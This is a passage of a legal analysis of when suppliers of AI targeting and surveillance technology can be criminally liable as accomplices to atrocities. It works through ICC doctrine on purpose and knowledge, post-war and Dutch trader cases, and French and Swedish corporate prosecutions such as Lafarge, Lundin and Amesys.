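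A separate offence in national law would avoid much of this. Legislators could make it a crime to supply targeting or surveillance systems without carrying out specified checks when there are clear warning signs about the customer, with a much lower sentence than for complicity. Companies would know in advance what they had to check, and courts would not have to call someone an accomplice to genocide for misjudging a risk. Jens Ohlin's proposal for a lesser offence of knowingly facilitating atrocities follows similar reasoning.

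## What does the International Criminal Court require?

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a crime or attempted crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A sales manager who has seen Saturday's list can therefore argue at the ICC that her only purpose was to earn her commission. Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to a group's crime, may defeat that argument.

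The court has not yet tried anyone for supplying technology, so the ICRC blog post on providers of AI targeting systems has to rely on cases about militia leaders and bribed witnesses.

Article 25(3)(c) requires a person who assists a crime to have the purpose of facilitating it. This applies even to a person who assists by "providing the means for its commission", a phrase that might seem to be aimed at arms dealers and software firms. A writer on the law blog Rethinking SLIC, who considers how the Statute would apply to arms executives, points out that the phrase only gives an example of assistance.

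### Where the wording came from

Lawyers usually trace the Rome Statute's phrase "for the purpose of facilitating" to the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, an accomplice acts "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. An early draft also covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the institute dropped that part. Defence lawyers at the ICC can therefore argue that the statute's negotiators borrowed from a text whose drafters had considered a knowledge standard and rejected it.

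Prosecutors can also draw on the Model Penal Code's rule for crimes whose definition includes a result, such as a death. Under that rule, an accomplice needs only the mental state about the result that the crime itself requires. So an accomplice must want to help with the conduct, but a lesser mental state may be enough for its consequences. The Rome Statute has no such rule for accomplices, though Article 30 might have the same effect.

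Rethinking SLIC doubts that anyone needs the American code to understand "purpose", an ordinary English word. According to the paper, the drafting history suggests that the delegates included the word deliberately.

### Three readings of "purpose"

On the strictest reading, the accomplice must be trying to help with the crime. The sales manager would not meet this standard, because she would be just as happy if the unit paid for the licence and never used it. That would change if the firm charged the unit for each house destroyed, because she would then need the bombing to go ahead to be paid, and people normally intend the means to their ends.

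Aksenova argues that facilitating the crime can be one aim among several, so an executive who acts mainly for money can still have the required purpose. This is persuasive, since a contract killer also works for money and still intends the killing. But Aksenova would also infer the purpose from a company's decision to keep delivering and renewing contracts despite reports of atrocities. That inference is weaker, because a seller who was indifferent to the atrocities would do the same.

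The broadest reading treats near-certain knowledge as enough. The legal scholars Elies van Sliedregt and Alex Popova, quoted on Rethinking SLIC, think it artificial to distinguish someone who intends a consequence from someone who knows it will follow and acts anyway. "Knowledge thus equals intention," they conclude. Article 30 gives this view some support, because under it a person intends a consequence if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. But Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", and the words "for the purpose of" appear to provide otherwise. Those words would also be pointless if they merely repeated a rule that already applied.

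Even the broadest reading is stricter than the tribunals' probability test. Mahony (2017) explains in *ICC Statute Article 25* that the judges in the appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga took "ordinary course of events" to mean virtual certainty.

| What the sales manager knows and wants | Facilitating the crime must be the aim | It may be one aim among several | Near-certain knowledge is enough |
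|---|---|---|---|
| She has seen Saturday's list and wants only her commission | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless judges infer a second aim | Can be guilty |
| She has seen the list, renews mainly for her commission and also wants the families dead | Arguably not guilty | Can be guilty | Can be guilty |
| She has seen no list, thinks the unit will probably bomb families and wants only her commission | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

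Under customary law she could be guilty in every row.

### The bribed witnesses in *Bemba and others*

ICC judges first convicted someone of aiding and abetting in 2016, in a case about false testimony. While Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, was on trial over his militia's crimes in the Central African Republic, he and four associates interfered with defence witnesses. The judges convicted one associate, Fidèle Babala, of aiding because he had helped to pay two of the witnesses. The Statute treats such offences against the administration of justice separately from atrocity crimes.

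Before *Bemba*, pre-trial judges had read the word "purpose" literally. In 2011, in the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of a Rwandan rebel group, they wrote that "knowledge is not enough for responsibility under this Article". The *Bemba* judges agreed that an aider must aim to facilitate the offence. But they added that this higher standard "relates to the accessory's facilitation, not the principal offence". For the offence itself they applied Article 30, so it is enough that the aider knows the offence is almost certain to occur.

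Aksenova takes this to mean that a dealer can be guilty if he intends to supply arms and knows that the buyer uses them in crimes. That would bring the ICC close to the customary standard. Rethinking SLIC objects that every arms executive intends the weapons to be useful to the customer, so a purpose test would exclude nobody if the purpose need not concern the crime. It also complains that the judges cited no legal authority for the distinction and that the appeal judges never reviewed it.

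The German scholar Thomas Weigend, whom the same writer quotes, offers a narrower version. An arms trader who sells to a dictator must have the purpose of facilitating the dictator's use of armed force. He need not want that force used against unarmed civilians, but he must know that it will be. This requirement still excludes a sales manager who does not care whether the unit ever bombs anything. An engineer who wants the air force to win its war has the required purpose, even if she regrets the deaths of the families.

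Weigend's version seems the best compromise between the text and the *Bemba* judgment, although it oddly puts an engineer who believes in the war at greater legal risk than a sales manager who is indifferent to it. The facts of *Bemba* don't settle whether he is right, because a secret payment to a false witness has no lawful use, so anyone who knowingly helps to make one almost certainly wants the witness to lie. Targeting software has lawful uses, and a supplier may want those and merely tolerate the unlawful ones.

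### The conviction of Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona

On 24 July 2025 the ICC convicted two leaders of the Anti-Balaka, a militia that attacked Muslim civilians in the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014. Alfred Yekatom had led fighters, while Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona had provided money and logistical support and acted as the movement's political front man. Prosecutors had charged Ngaïssona mainly as a principal, but the judges convicted him only as an accomplice under Article 25(3)(c). They sentenced him to 12 years in prison and Yekatom to 15, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC convicts Yekatom and Ngaïssona of war crimes and crimes against humanity*.

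**How much the help mattered.** The *Bemba* judges had required no minimum amount of help, only that it "furthered, advanced or facilitated" the offence. According to Heinze's *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, the judges in that case found that Ngaïssona's support had "a positive effect" on the crimes committed during the attack on Bangui, the capital. But they wrote that the law did not require them to assess whether his actions had any effect. The "positive effect" therefore looks more like a factual finding than a threshold prosecutors must meet.

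Heinze, a criminal law scholar, thinks this makes assistance too vague. Ngaïssona's lawyers had argued that some of his payments were closer to humanitarian aid than to financing a war. The judges replied that they would apply the elements in the Statute, and declined to create a special rule for neutral contributions. Heinze would at least require that the help increased the risk of the crime. Hajdin's similar test would loosen customary law but tighten the ICC's rules. It might protect a firm that runs an army's payroll, but would do little for the maker of a tool that picks targets.

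The judges found that Ngaïssona gave his support for the purpose of facilitating the attack on Bangui. They did not require him to desire every crime that followed. Heinze reports that they followed *Bemba* and considered it enough that he knew of the militia's violent anti-Muslim agenda and knew that its fighters would murder, persecute and drive out civilians in the ordinary course of events. Judge Kovács dissented on this part of the judgment.

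This is close to Weigend's version, and it creates a legal risk for a supplier who openly supports a customer's war. If the staff of a software firm want the air force to win and know that it is secretly bombing family homes, the *Ngaïssona* reasoning suggests that they can be accomplices to those bombings even if they deplore them. The judgment is less useful against someone who wants only revenue. Ngaïssona was a committed leader of the movement he financed, so the judges did not have to decide whether he would still have been liable if he had been indifferent to the attack.

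The judges accepted that an Anti-Balaka fighter had raped a 19-year-old woman during the attack on the town of Bossangoa, but they did not convict Ngaïssona of aiding the rape. In the second part of his post, Heinze explains that Ngaïssona was virtually certain that the attacks would lead to killings and forced displacement, but not that they would lead to rape. Under the tribunals' rule, prosecutors could have argued that he only needed to realise that one of several crimes would probably happen. A supplier's lawyers at the ICC will want to examine what their client knew about each crime charged, because staff who know that an air force bombs homes may not know that it also tortures captured pilots.

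The judges in the trial also ruled on wilful blindness, though by prosecutors rather than accomplices. Defence lawyers argued that the prosecutors had ignored obvious signs that some of their evidence was false, and that the court should treat them as having known it. The judges held that only actual knowledge would have barred the prosecutors from relying on the evidence. Heinze thinks Article 30 does not require such a narrow view of knowledge, and he expects the question to come up again. Until it does, the ruling gives some help to a sales manager who refused to open the strike reports.

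Ngaïssona's lawyers asked for more time to prepare an appeal, and the appeal judges do not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Later decisions have added little. On 16 July 2026, judges sent Khaled El Hishri, a senior figure at a prison in Tripoli, for trial on charges that include aiding and abetting. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on confirmation of the charges* (2026) covers aiding, ordering and common-purpose contribution together in three paragraphs. The judges inferred the mental state for all three from evidence that El Hishri had personally committed crimes against prisoners. In September, the court convicted Mahamat Said Abdel Kani, who had overseen the beating of detainees, according to CNA's *ICC convicts Central African Republic rebel leader* (2026). Neither case involves a distant supplier who says she only wanted to be paid.

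### Contributing to a group's crime

Article 25(3)(d) gives prosecutors two alternatives for the contributor's mental state. The second requires knowledge that the group intends to commit the crime and does not mention the contributor's purpose. If the officers who drew up Saturday's list are acting together and the sales manager knows what they intend, she can meet this standard even if her aim is to earn a commission.

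The provision began as a compromise. Aksenova recounts that some delegations wanted the Statute to include conspiracy, the offence of agreeing to commit a crime. Others thought a court should punish only conduct that leads to harm. The negotiators settled on wording from a 1997 treaty against terrorist bombings.

Aksenova illustrates the difference between the two provisions with a militia. Someone who tells the militia where to find civilians to execute helps with a particular crime, which is aiding under Article 25(3)(c). Someone who supplies ammunition to a militia known for war crimes contributes to a group, which the other provision covers. AI can provide both kinds of help. A model that proposes a family's house as a target helps with a particular attack, while a year's subscription to the model supports the group that carries it out.

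A prosecutor would first have to identify a group of people with a common criminal purpose. An army will often not qualify, because most of its members may be trying to fight lawfully. Commanders who adopted a secret policy of bombing family homes would qualify. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, judges held that such a purpose can arise spontaneously and that a court can infer it from what the group does together. But one officer acting alone is not a group. And if the officers are merely reckless about who is in the houses, they may not intend to attack civilians, in which case the supplier cannot know of such an intention.

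The judges in *Mbarushimana* required a "significant" contribution under Article 25(3)(d). They worried that, without some minimum, the article would reach every landlord, grocer, secretary and taxpayer who did anything to help a criminal group. Mbarushimana had run his group's publicity from Paris while its fighters were in eastern Congo. The judges declined to send him for trial, partly because they did not think he had contributed significantly to the group's crimes.

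The judges' considerations for deciding whether a contribution is significant also included whether the person kept contributing after learning of the group's criminal purpose and whether he tried to prevent the crimes. The case against an AI provider's staff is therefore stronger if the firm keeps serving a model after they learn of the bombings. If the firm blocks the model from ranking homes, the staff can cite this in their defense.

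Not everyone accepted the threshold. Judge Fernández de Gurmendi made her remarks about food and utilities in the appeal over this decision.

The judges who convicted Katanga in 2014 kept the word "significant" but gave it a more practical meaning. A contribution is significant if it influences whether the crime happens or how the perpetrators commit it. Katanga had helped supply weapons to a militia that attacked the village of Bogoro. According to Aksenova, the judges considered his help significant because the weapons gave the militia a military advantage that enabled it to attack civilians there.

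Katanga's test fits targeting software well. The tool in the earlier worked example influenced both how many family homes the air force bombed and which ones. An ordinary payroll system would probably influence neither. Cloud storage's influence would depend on whether the analysts needed the stored data to find the homes.

Aksenova writes that prosecutors relying on the knowledge alternative must establish that the person knew of each crime the group intended to commit, so it is not enough that a supplier knew of the group's bad reputation. In *Katanga*, the judges convicted the defendant of contributing to murder and pillage but acquitted him over the rapes at Bogoro, which they did not consider part of the group's common purpose. Aksenova thinks press and NGO reports can help to prove awareness. Reports of a policy still in force would be more useful against an executive than reports of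 a single massacre two years earlier.

### Does the group route make "purpose" unimportant?

*Rethinking SLIC* argues that lawyers have spent too much effort on the purpose requirement. The lowest mental standard for assistance under the Statute is knowledge of the group's intention, and a prosecutor with a choice will normally rely on the provision that is easier to prove. Few suppliers would then escape liability even if "purpose" in Article 25(3)(c) were read in its ordinary sense, so there would be no need to stretch that provision to cover them.

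That argument is largely right for an organised campaign. It also explains the Statute's structure, in which an aider with a criminal purpose can be guilty for a small amount of help, while an outsider who merely knows about the crime must contribute significantly. Prosecutors also have no obvious reason to prefer the aiding charge for the sentence it brings. Katanga, who knowingly contributed to a group's crimes, received 12 years, the same sentence as Ngaïssona, though their crimes were too different for an exact comparison.

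Purpose would still matter when a lone officer uses a chatbot to plan a murder, because there is no group. It would also matter when a supplier's contribution is real but too small to be significant, as when a consultant spends an afternoon fixing a database. A third case is a sales manager who thinks the unit will probably bomb families but is not sure. She lacks knowledge under both provisions, and her lawyers would resist a charge that depended on how strongly she suspected it.

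Prosecutors can take both theories to trial. In El Hishri's case, the International Criminal Court allowed them to do so in addition or as alternatives to treating him as a principal. A supplier's lawyers should therefore expect to answer both theories, and evidence that their client cared only about money would help them rebut only one.

### Which suppliers the court could try

The ICC can try only people, so its judges could not order an AI company to pay reparations even if they convicted its executives, as Rethinking SLIC notes. A conviction might still encourage victims or prosecutors to pursue the company in a national court.

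Under Article 12, the court has jurisdiction if the crime took place on a member state's territory or if the accused is a national of a member state. The location of the company's headquarters does not determine jurisdiction. In 2019 a group of NGOs asked the Prosecutor to examine European arms executives over the bombing of Yemen. Aksenova points out that the court could have jurisdiction even though Yemen, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not joined it, because the executives were nationals of countries that had.

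France is a member of the court, but the United States is not. Suppose two engineers at a Californian firm, one American and one French, knowingly help an air force to bomb civilians. If the bombs fall in a member state, the court can try either engineer. If they fall in a non-member state, it can ordinarily try only the French one. The answer is less clear if the American did the work at a data centre in Ireland, a member state, and the bombs fell in a non-member state. Her lawyers would argue that the crime took place where the bombs fell, and prosecutors would argue that part of the relevant conduct took place in Ireland.

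Non-member states can also accept the court's jurisdiction. Libya did so on 12 May 2025 for its territory from 2011 to the end of 2027, according to the International Criminal Court. Such a declaration can cover many past years, so a sale that was outside the court's jurisdiction when staff signed the contract may later fall within it. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation, as it did with Libya in 2011, but the United States could veto a referral that threatened American staff. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court would have jurisdiction over the school strike at Minab only if Iran made a declaration, the Security Council referred the situation, or the suspect was a national of a member state.

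The court has no police force and relies on states to make arrests. Germany arrested El Hishri on 16 July 2025, six days after the judges issued their warrant. An American executive named in such a warrant would be unlikely to be arrested in California, but would risk arrest on a business trip to Berlin. The court must also leave a case to a state with jurisdiction if that state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. A supplier may therefore be more likely to face prosecutors at home than at the court.

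## How have criminal courts judged businesses that supplied the means?

The ICC has never tried a supplier of technology, but military courts after the Second World War and national courts since then have judged businesspeople who sold poison gas, chemicals or weapons to perpetrators of atrocities, or who paid the perpetrators. None of the convictions depended on proof that the accused wanted the crimes to happen. The case closest to AI, a French investigation into the sale of internet surveillance equipment to Libya, has not reached trial.

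### Two verdicts on the same gas

Zyklon B was a pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide. The SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps, used it to kill lice and to murder people, above all at Auschwitz. Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that distributed the gas and taught customers to use it. In March 1946 a British military court tried him with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and his gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The charge was that they had supplied the gas "well knowing" that the SS would use it to exterminate Allied nationals.

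The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the court's officers, told them that the prosecution had to prove that someone had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. He did not include a requirement that the accused wanted the prisoners to die.

The SS did use the gas to fumigate buildings and clothes, and Tesch said he had believed that was its only use. Former employees contradicted him. A bookkeeper testified to reading a travel report in which Tesch described a proposal to kill Jews with the gas and his own offer to train SS men to do it. A secretary testified that Tesch had come back from Berlin and told her about the use of the gas on human beings.

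No witness gave direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew. But he ran the firm while Tesch travelled, which was up to 200 days a year, and he could read the travel reports and see how much gas was going to Auschwitz. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them in May 1946.

The court acquitted Drosihn, who inspected and repaired delousing chambers. The judge advocate had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew about how the SS used the gas, unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz. The court gave no reasons for its verdicts, so it may have acquitted him for lack of influence, lack of knowledge or both.

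A junior engineer at an AI company could cite Drosihn's acquittal if she maintains a general product and has no say in who buys it. The acquittal would help her much less if she tunes a system for the unit that is bombing families. Her own work would then assist the bombing, and under the tribunals' later case law it would not matter that someone else signed the contract.

The chemical group IG Farben owned 42.5% of Degesch, the company that supplied Tesch's firm with Zyklon B. Three IG Farben executives sat on Degesch's supervisory board. In July 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted all three, although it convicted 13 of their colleagues of other crimes, such as exploiting forced labour. The judges accepted that the SS had used Degesch's gas for mass murder, but found that the three executives had little influence over Degesch's management and no significant knowledge of how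 its customers used it.

In the Zyklon B case, prosecutors pointed to the large quantities of gas that went to the camps. The judges replied that quantity alone did not prove knowledge, because crowded and insanitary camps need a lot of insecticide. Weinbacher's conviction is consistent with this, since he also ran the firm for much of the year and had access to Tesch's travel reports. Similarly, if an army's use of an AI model suddenly tripled, that alone would not prove that the supplier knew of atrocities, because the army might be translating documents or planning food deliveries. A prosecutor would need something closer to the travel reports, such as a support request in which an analyst explains what the queries are for.

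Degesch's managing director, Gerhard Peters, knew more than the board did because an SS officer, Kurt Gerstein, had told him in 1943 that he needed the gas to kill people. German courts at first convicted Peters, but a Frankfurt court acquitted him in 1955 because nobody had proved that the SS killed anyone with the gas he supplied through Gerstein. The judges in Charles Taylor's appeal later ruled that prosecutors don't need such proof when a supplier has helped to carry out a criminal plan.

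### Money for the SS

Friedrich Flick, who controlled one of Germany's largest coal and steel groups, belonged to a circle of businessmen and officials around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. For several years Flick's group gave Himmler 100,000 Reichsmarks a year. Otto Steinbrinck, another industrialist in the circle, arranged similar payments from a different steel company.

In December 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Flick and Steinbrinck of supporting the SS. The judges held that a person who knowingly supports such an organisation with influence and money is at least an accessory to its crimes, though they did not find that either man had approved of its atrocities. Prosecutors did not have to show how the SS had spent the money, because the judges considered it immaterial "whether it was spent on salaries or for lethal gas". Steinbrinck received five years in prison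 and Flick seven, though Flick's sentence also covered forced labour and plunder.

The judgment has limits as a precedent for suppliers. Flick and Steinbrinck made gifts, and the main Nuremberg tribunal had already declared the SS a criminal organisation. In 1949 another American tribunal refused to convict the banker Karl Rasche for lending money to SS enterprises that used slave labour. The judges thought such a loan might well be immoral but could hardly be called a crime. A company that sells an army software at the market price looks more like Rasche than Flick. But the distinction between a gift and a business deal is hard to defend when the donor and the lender both know what the money will pay for, and later courts that convicted traders have mostly ignored it.

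### Two Dutch traders

Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical has ordinary uses in textiles and ink, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in a single reaction. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds.

Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry, but Dutch judges did not believe him. He knew that Iraq was at war, newspapers had reported its use of poison gas from 1984, and he went on selling with misleading paperwork. The judges also had good evidence linking his deliveries to particular attacks. Using records that UN weapons inspectors had collected, they concluded that the deliveries had gone into gas that Iraq used in 1987 and 1988, by which time Iraq no longer had other sources of the chemical.

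Dutch law counts *dolus eventualis* as intent, so an accomplice is guilty if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance that his help will serve the crime. But the appeal judges in The Hague found that van Anraat was well aware that Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events, which is how Article 30 of the Rome Statute describes knowledge of a consequence. His conviction therefore did not depend on the lower Dutch standard.

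The trial judges sentenced him to 15 years in 2005 for complicity in war crimes. The appeal judges raised this to 17, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court took off six months because the proceedings had lasted too long. Both the trial and appeal judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds. Someone who sells the ingredients of a weapon can easily know that the buyer is killing people but not know the intent behind the killings.

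The case of Guus Kouwenhoven did test the lower standard. He ran timber companies in Liberia while Charles Taylor was president. In 2017 appeal judges in 's-Hertogenbosch found that he had imported weapons for Taylor on a company ship, in breach of a UN embargo, and had provided Taylor's forces with trucks, a company camp and some of his staff. Those forces killed and raped civilians and burned their homes in Liberia and neighbouring Guinea between 2000 and 2002.

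The judges convicted Kouwenhoven because he knew how Taylor's forces fought and knowingly accepted a considerable chance that they would commit war crimes with his help. They did not find that he wanted those crimes. As Hajdin notes, they did not insist on tracing each weapon to a crime. They sentenced him to 19 years, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. By then he was in South Africa, where courts refused to extradite him.

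Earlier Dutch judges had reached different results on much of the same evidence. In 2006 the trial judges convicted Kouwenhoven only of breaking the arms embargo, and in 2008 appeal judges acquitted him of everything, mainly because they distrusted the witnesses. The Supreme Court then ordered a new appeal. Prosecutors of an AI company might depend less on the memories of former fighters, because server logs record who asked for what and when.

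A Dutch court with jurisdiction over the software firm's sales manager could convict her even if she has seen no list of targets, as long as she accepts that the unit may well bomb more families and the court considers the chance of another bombing "considerable".

### Lafarge in Syria

The French cement company Lafarge kept a plant running in north-eastern Syria during the civil war. It evacuated its foreign managers in 2012, but Syrian employees continued working. To get staff and materials through checkpoints, its subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State (IS), through intermediaries. IS seized the plant in September 2014.

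In April 2026, a French trial court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism through these payments. In a separate proceeding, French investigating judges are still examining whether the company was complicit in crimes against humanity.

**What an accomplice company must know.** Investigating judges charged Lafarge with complicity in crimes against humanity in June 2018. In French procedure, such a charge means that evidence makes the accused's participation likely, and the judges decide later whether to order a trial. In November 2019 the Paris Court of Appeal struck out the complicity charge. It accepted that Lafarge had financed IS and that IS had probably committed crimes against humanity nearby. But Lafarge had paid to keep its plant open, and the court did not think this showed an intention to be associated with those crimes.

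The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned that decision on 7 September 2021. In *Appeal No 19-87.367* (2021), it stated the knowledge standard clearly. An accomplice need only know that others "are committing or will commit" a crime against humanity and that his help facilitates it. He need not belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan against civilians or approve of the crimes. The judges based this on a 1997 ruling in the case of Maurice Papon, a French official who had helped to deport Jews. They warned that a stricter test would let many acts of complicity go unpunished, even though the multiplication of such acts makes crimes against humanity possible.

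The judges also rejected the argument about profit, holding that whether an accomplice was pursuing a commercial activity "relates to motive rather than intent". They added that this applies to companies as well as people. The sales manager's argument that she cared only about her commission would therefore fail in France, even if it succeeded at the ICC.

The judges also wrote that knowingly paying several million dollars to an organisation "whose purpose is purely criminal" is sufficient for complicity. An army normally has lawful purposes too, as the Perišić judges stressed, so a vendor that sold an army a targeting system could argue that this statement does not cover the sale. The general test of awareness would still apply to the vendor.

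The Court of Appeal restored the complicity charge against Lafarge in May 2022, and the Court of Cassation upheld it in January 2024. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *The Lafarge case* (2026), a podcast by the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals of financing terrorism. The judges found that the company had paid almost €5.6 million to three armed groups (IS, the Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham) between 2013 and September 2014. An earlier internal inquiry put payments from the Syrian subsidiary's accounts at $15.6 million, but that figure covered a wider range of recipients.

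The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five, and had both men jailed immediately. It fined the company the maximum €1.125 million for financing terrorism. It also imposed a €4.57 million fine for breaching sanctions, which the company must pay jointly with four former executives.

These fines are small for a multinational. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary had pleaded guilty in October 2022 in a US Department of Justice case over the payments. The US penalty was about $778 million.

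The defendants said that the armed groups had extorted the money. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), a Justice Info report, the judges answered that Lafarge had been free to close the plant. It had also gained from the arrangement, which brought it raw materials, passes for its trucks and protection from Turkish competitors. An AI company would have a stronger claim than Lafarge to have had no choice if its government legally compelled it to supply a model, but not if it merely feared losing a contract.

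Kiefer and Lavite (2026), in *An unprecedented verdict*, report that the judges accepted awareness of what the groups were doing as sufficient proof of intent, even though the defendants did not share the groups' ideology. Kiefer and Lavite work for Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, the two organisations that brought the original complaint. The business law firm Gide reads the judgment similarly but objects, in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), that the judges reduced the mental element to nothing.

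That is an exaggeration, because the judges still required knowledge that the money was going to terrorist organisations. Gide is right that the offence is broad. Under French law, someone finances terrorism by paying money knowing that the recipient intends it for terrorist acts, whether or not an attack follows. Complicity in a crime against humanity requires an actual crime and help that facilitated it. The April verdict therefore does not establish that Lafarge was an accomplice to any massacre.

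Some of the judges' findings would still help prosecutors in the complicity case. The judges found that the money helped the groups arm themselves and train fighters. The presiding judge also said that "no one could have been unaware" of IS's atrocities, and she mentioned the genocide of the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq. But that genocide began in August 2014, only weeks before the payments ended, so most of the money had already been paid. The earlier killings and abductions around Raqqa, which UN investigators were reporting from the summer of 2013, fit the dates of the payments better.

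All the defendants appealed on 28 April, Gide writes, so the convictions are not final.

### Lundin Oil in Sudan

Swedish prosecutors have charged two oil executives with complicity in grave war crimes. Ian Lundin chaired the company then called Lundin Oil, and Alexandre Schneiter was a senior manager who later became its chief executive. The charges concern events between 1999 and 2003 in Block 5A, a concession in what is now South Sudan.

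Prosecutors allege that the company asked Sudan's government to have the army secure the area for oil exploration, and that its executives knew the army and allied militias would have to take it by force. Those forces then allegedly bombed villages, shot civilians and burned their homes. Gauld's *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict*, a student note that also discusses military AI, goes further and states as fact that the company paid forces to clear the land of civilians, though no court has found this.

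Both men deny the charges. The company has said that no evidence links its representatives to the alleged crimes. One of the defence lawyers, Per E. Samuelson, said he expected a complete acquittal and thought any other result unthinkable (Johansson, 2026, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*).

The trial opened in September 2023 and ended on 28 May 2026. The judges had planned to deliver their judgment on 3 December 2026 but needed more time to write it. They will now deliver it on 17 February 2027, according to a notice from the Stockholm District Court (Stockholms tingsrätt), *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

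Swedish law recognises a form of intent based on indifference. A person has this intent if she is aware of a risk and would have acted the same way even if certain of the result. A sales manager who cares only about her commission fits this description fairly well. If the judges convict on that basis, the judgment will matter to any supplier who saw warnings and kept supplying.

The help alleged in Lundin differs from a sale. Prosecutors say the executives' requests gave the army a reason to attack, whereas an AI provider usually supplies a tool to an army that already has its own reasons. A conviction might therefore do little to clarify how useful a product must be to the perpetrators for its supplier to be complicit. Gauld thinks that, whatever its result, the trial shows that some form of corporate accountability is possible. That seems too generous, because the judgment will come more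 than 27 years after the first alleged crimes.

### Surveillance technology in Libya and Egypt

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting communications and analysing the data. Human rights organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2011, and six Libyan victims later joined the case. They allege that Gaddafi's security services used the system to find opponents, whom they then arrested and tortured. In March 2016 investigators received dozens of documents from those services, which reportedly show that the services used the system extensively for this purpose.

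Amesys has said that it signed the contract while Western governments were restoring relations with Gaddafi, and that Libya wanted help against terrorism. This could matter in deciding what the company knew. Police in many countries lawfully intercept communications, so the sale alone proves little about what the company's staff expected. But Libya's use of torture was publicly known in 2007, and anything the staff learned while installing or maintaining the system would weaken the defence.

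Investigating judges charged Amesys, two of its executives and two employees with complicity in torture in June and July 2021. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives but cancelled those against the employees. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, an entry in a database of war crimes cases, still listed all three as charged when last updated in April 2025. By then the investigating judges had appointed a technical expert. No trial date appears to have been set.

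A related French investigation concerns Egypt. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* says that the federation and its French member organisation complained to prosecutors in November 2017, accusing Nexa Technologies of selling surveillance equipment to President Sisi's government. They described Nexa as Amesys under a new name. Judges charged four managers and executives in 2021. That October they also charged Nexa itself with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"* (2021).

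In a May 2024 reply, Nexa Technologies (2024) denied selling spyware. It said its product recorded which internet addresses communicated with which servers, but could not read messages or locate people precisely. It added that the sale had gone through French export control, that the customer had removed the product in about 2019, and that an appeal court had dropped the charge. Nexa also said it had nothing to do with the Libyan sale and had ceased business in 2022.

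The Libyan case against Amesys remains open on the latest available information, while Nexa says the charge against it no longer stands. Nexa's technical defence would not be complete in every case, because a record of who contacted whom can be enough to identify a dissident's friends even if nobody reads a message. The export check also offers limited protection. It may help to show that the staff believed the sale was lawful, but officials who examine a licence application do not know what an engineer later sees on the customer's screens.

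Amesys's surveillance system is a closer parallel to AI than cement or mustard gas, because surveillance AI also sorts through communications to find people. Such cases can be slow, and in this one the judges charged Amesys almost ten years after the complaint. An AI product would have gone through many versions in that time, so prosecutors would need records of the version the customer was using when the crimes took place.

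### Which countries can prosecute the company

The post-war courts and the Dutch courts in these cases tried individuals. France could try Lafarge itself because French law has allowed the prosecution of companies since 1994. The Netherlands, Belgium, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia also allow it. Germany does not, although its authorities can impose administrative fines on a company when its managers commit crimes.

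Swedish courts can order a company to pay a corporate fine and hand over the profits of a crime committed in the course of its business. In the Lundin case, prosecutors said in 2023 that they were seeking a fine of 3 million kronor and about 2.4 billion kronor in alleged profits, roughly 800 times the fine, from the company, now called Orrön Energy.

A country whose laws allow it to prosecute companies must still have jurisdiction in the particular case, for example because the company is based there or did part of the relevant work there. Some states can try foreigners for atrocity crimes committed abroad, but usually only if the suspect is present, and it is not always clear what presence means for a company. An American AI developer with a large office in Paris would be at greater risk of prosecution in France than one that only has French customers.

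Lafarge's lawyers argued that the parent company was not responsible for its Syrian subsidiary because it was a separate legal entity. Kiefer and Lavite report that the judges rejected this argument because the parent controlled the subsidiary's strategy, operations and finances. One executive had called the subsidiary a "paper structure". Courts could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that sells to armies through a separate government subsidiary if executives at the parent approve the contracts.

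### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind, so courts need a rule for deciding what it knew. Suppose a support engineer at the software firm sees that the unit's queries concern occupied houses, and a policy analyst there reads in a UN report that the unit bombs families. The sales manager, who has heard from neither, renews the licence. Nobody at the firm has all the facts, and probably none of the three is an accomplice.

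French law makes a company criminally responsible for what its governing bodies or representatives do on its behalf. In practice, a prosecutor looks for someone senior who knowingly took part. An engineer's knowledge would not count unless it reached such a person. English law traditionally used a similar rule, which favoured large companies because their directors are furthest from the details. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023, making companies liable for those their senior managers commit.

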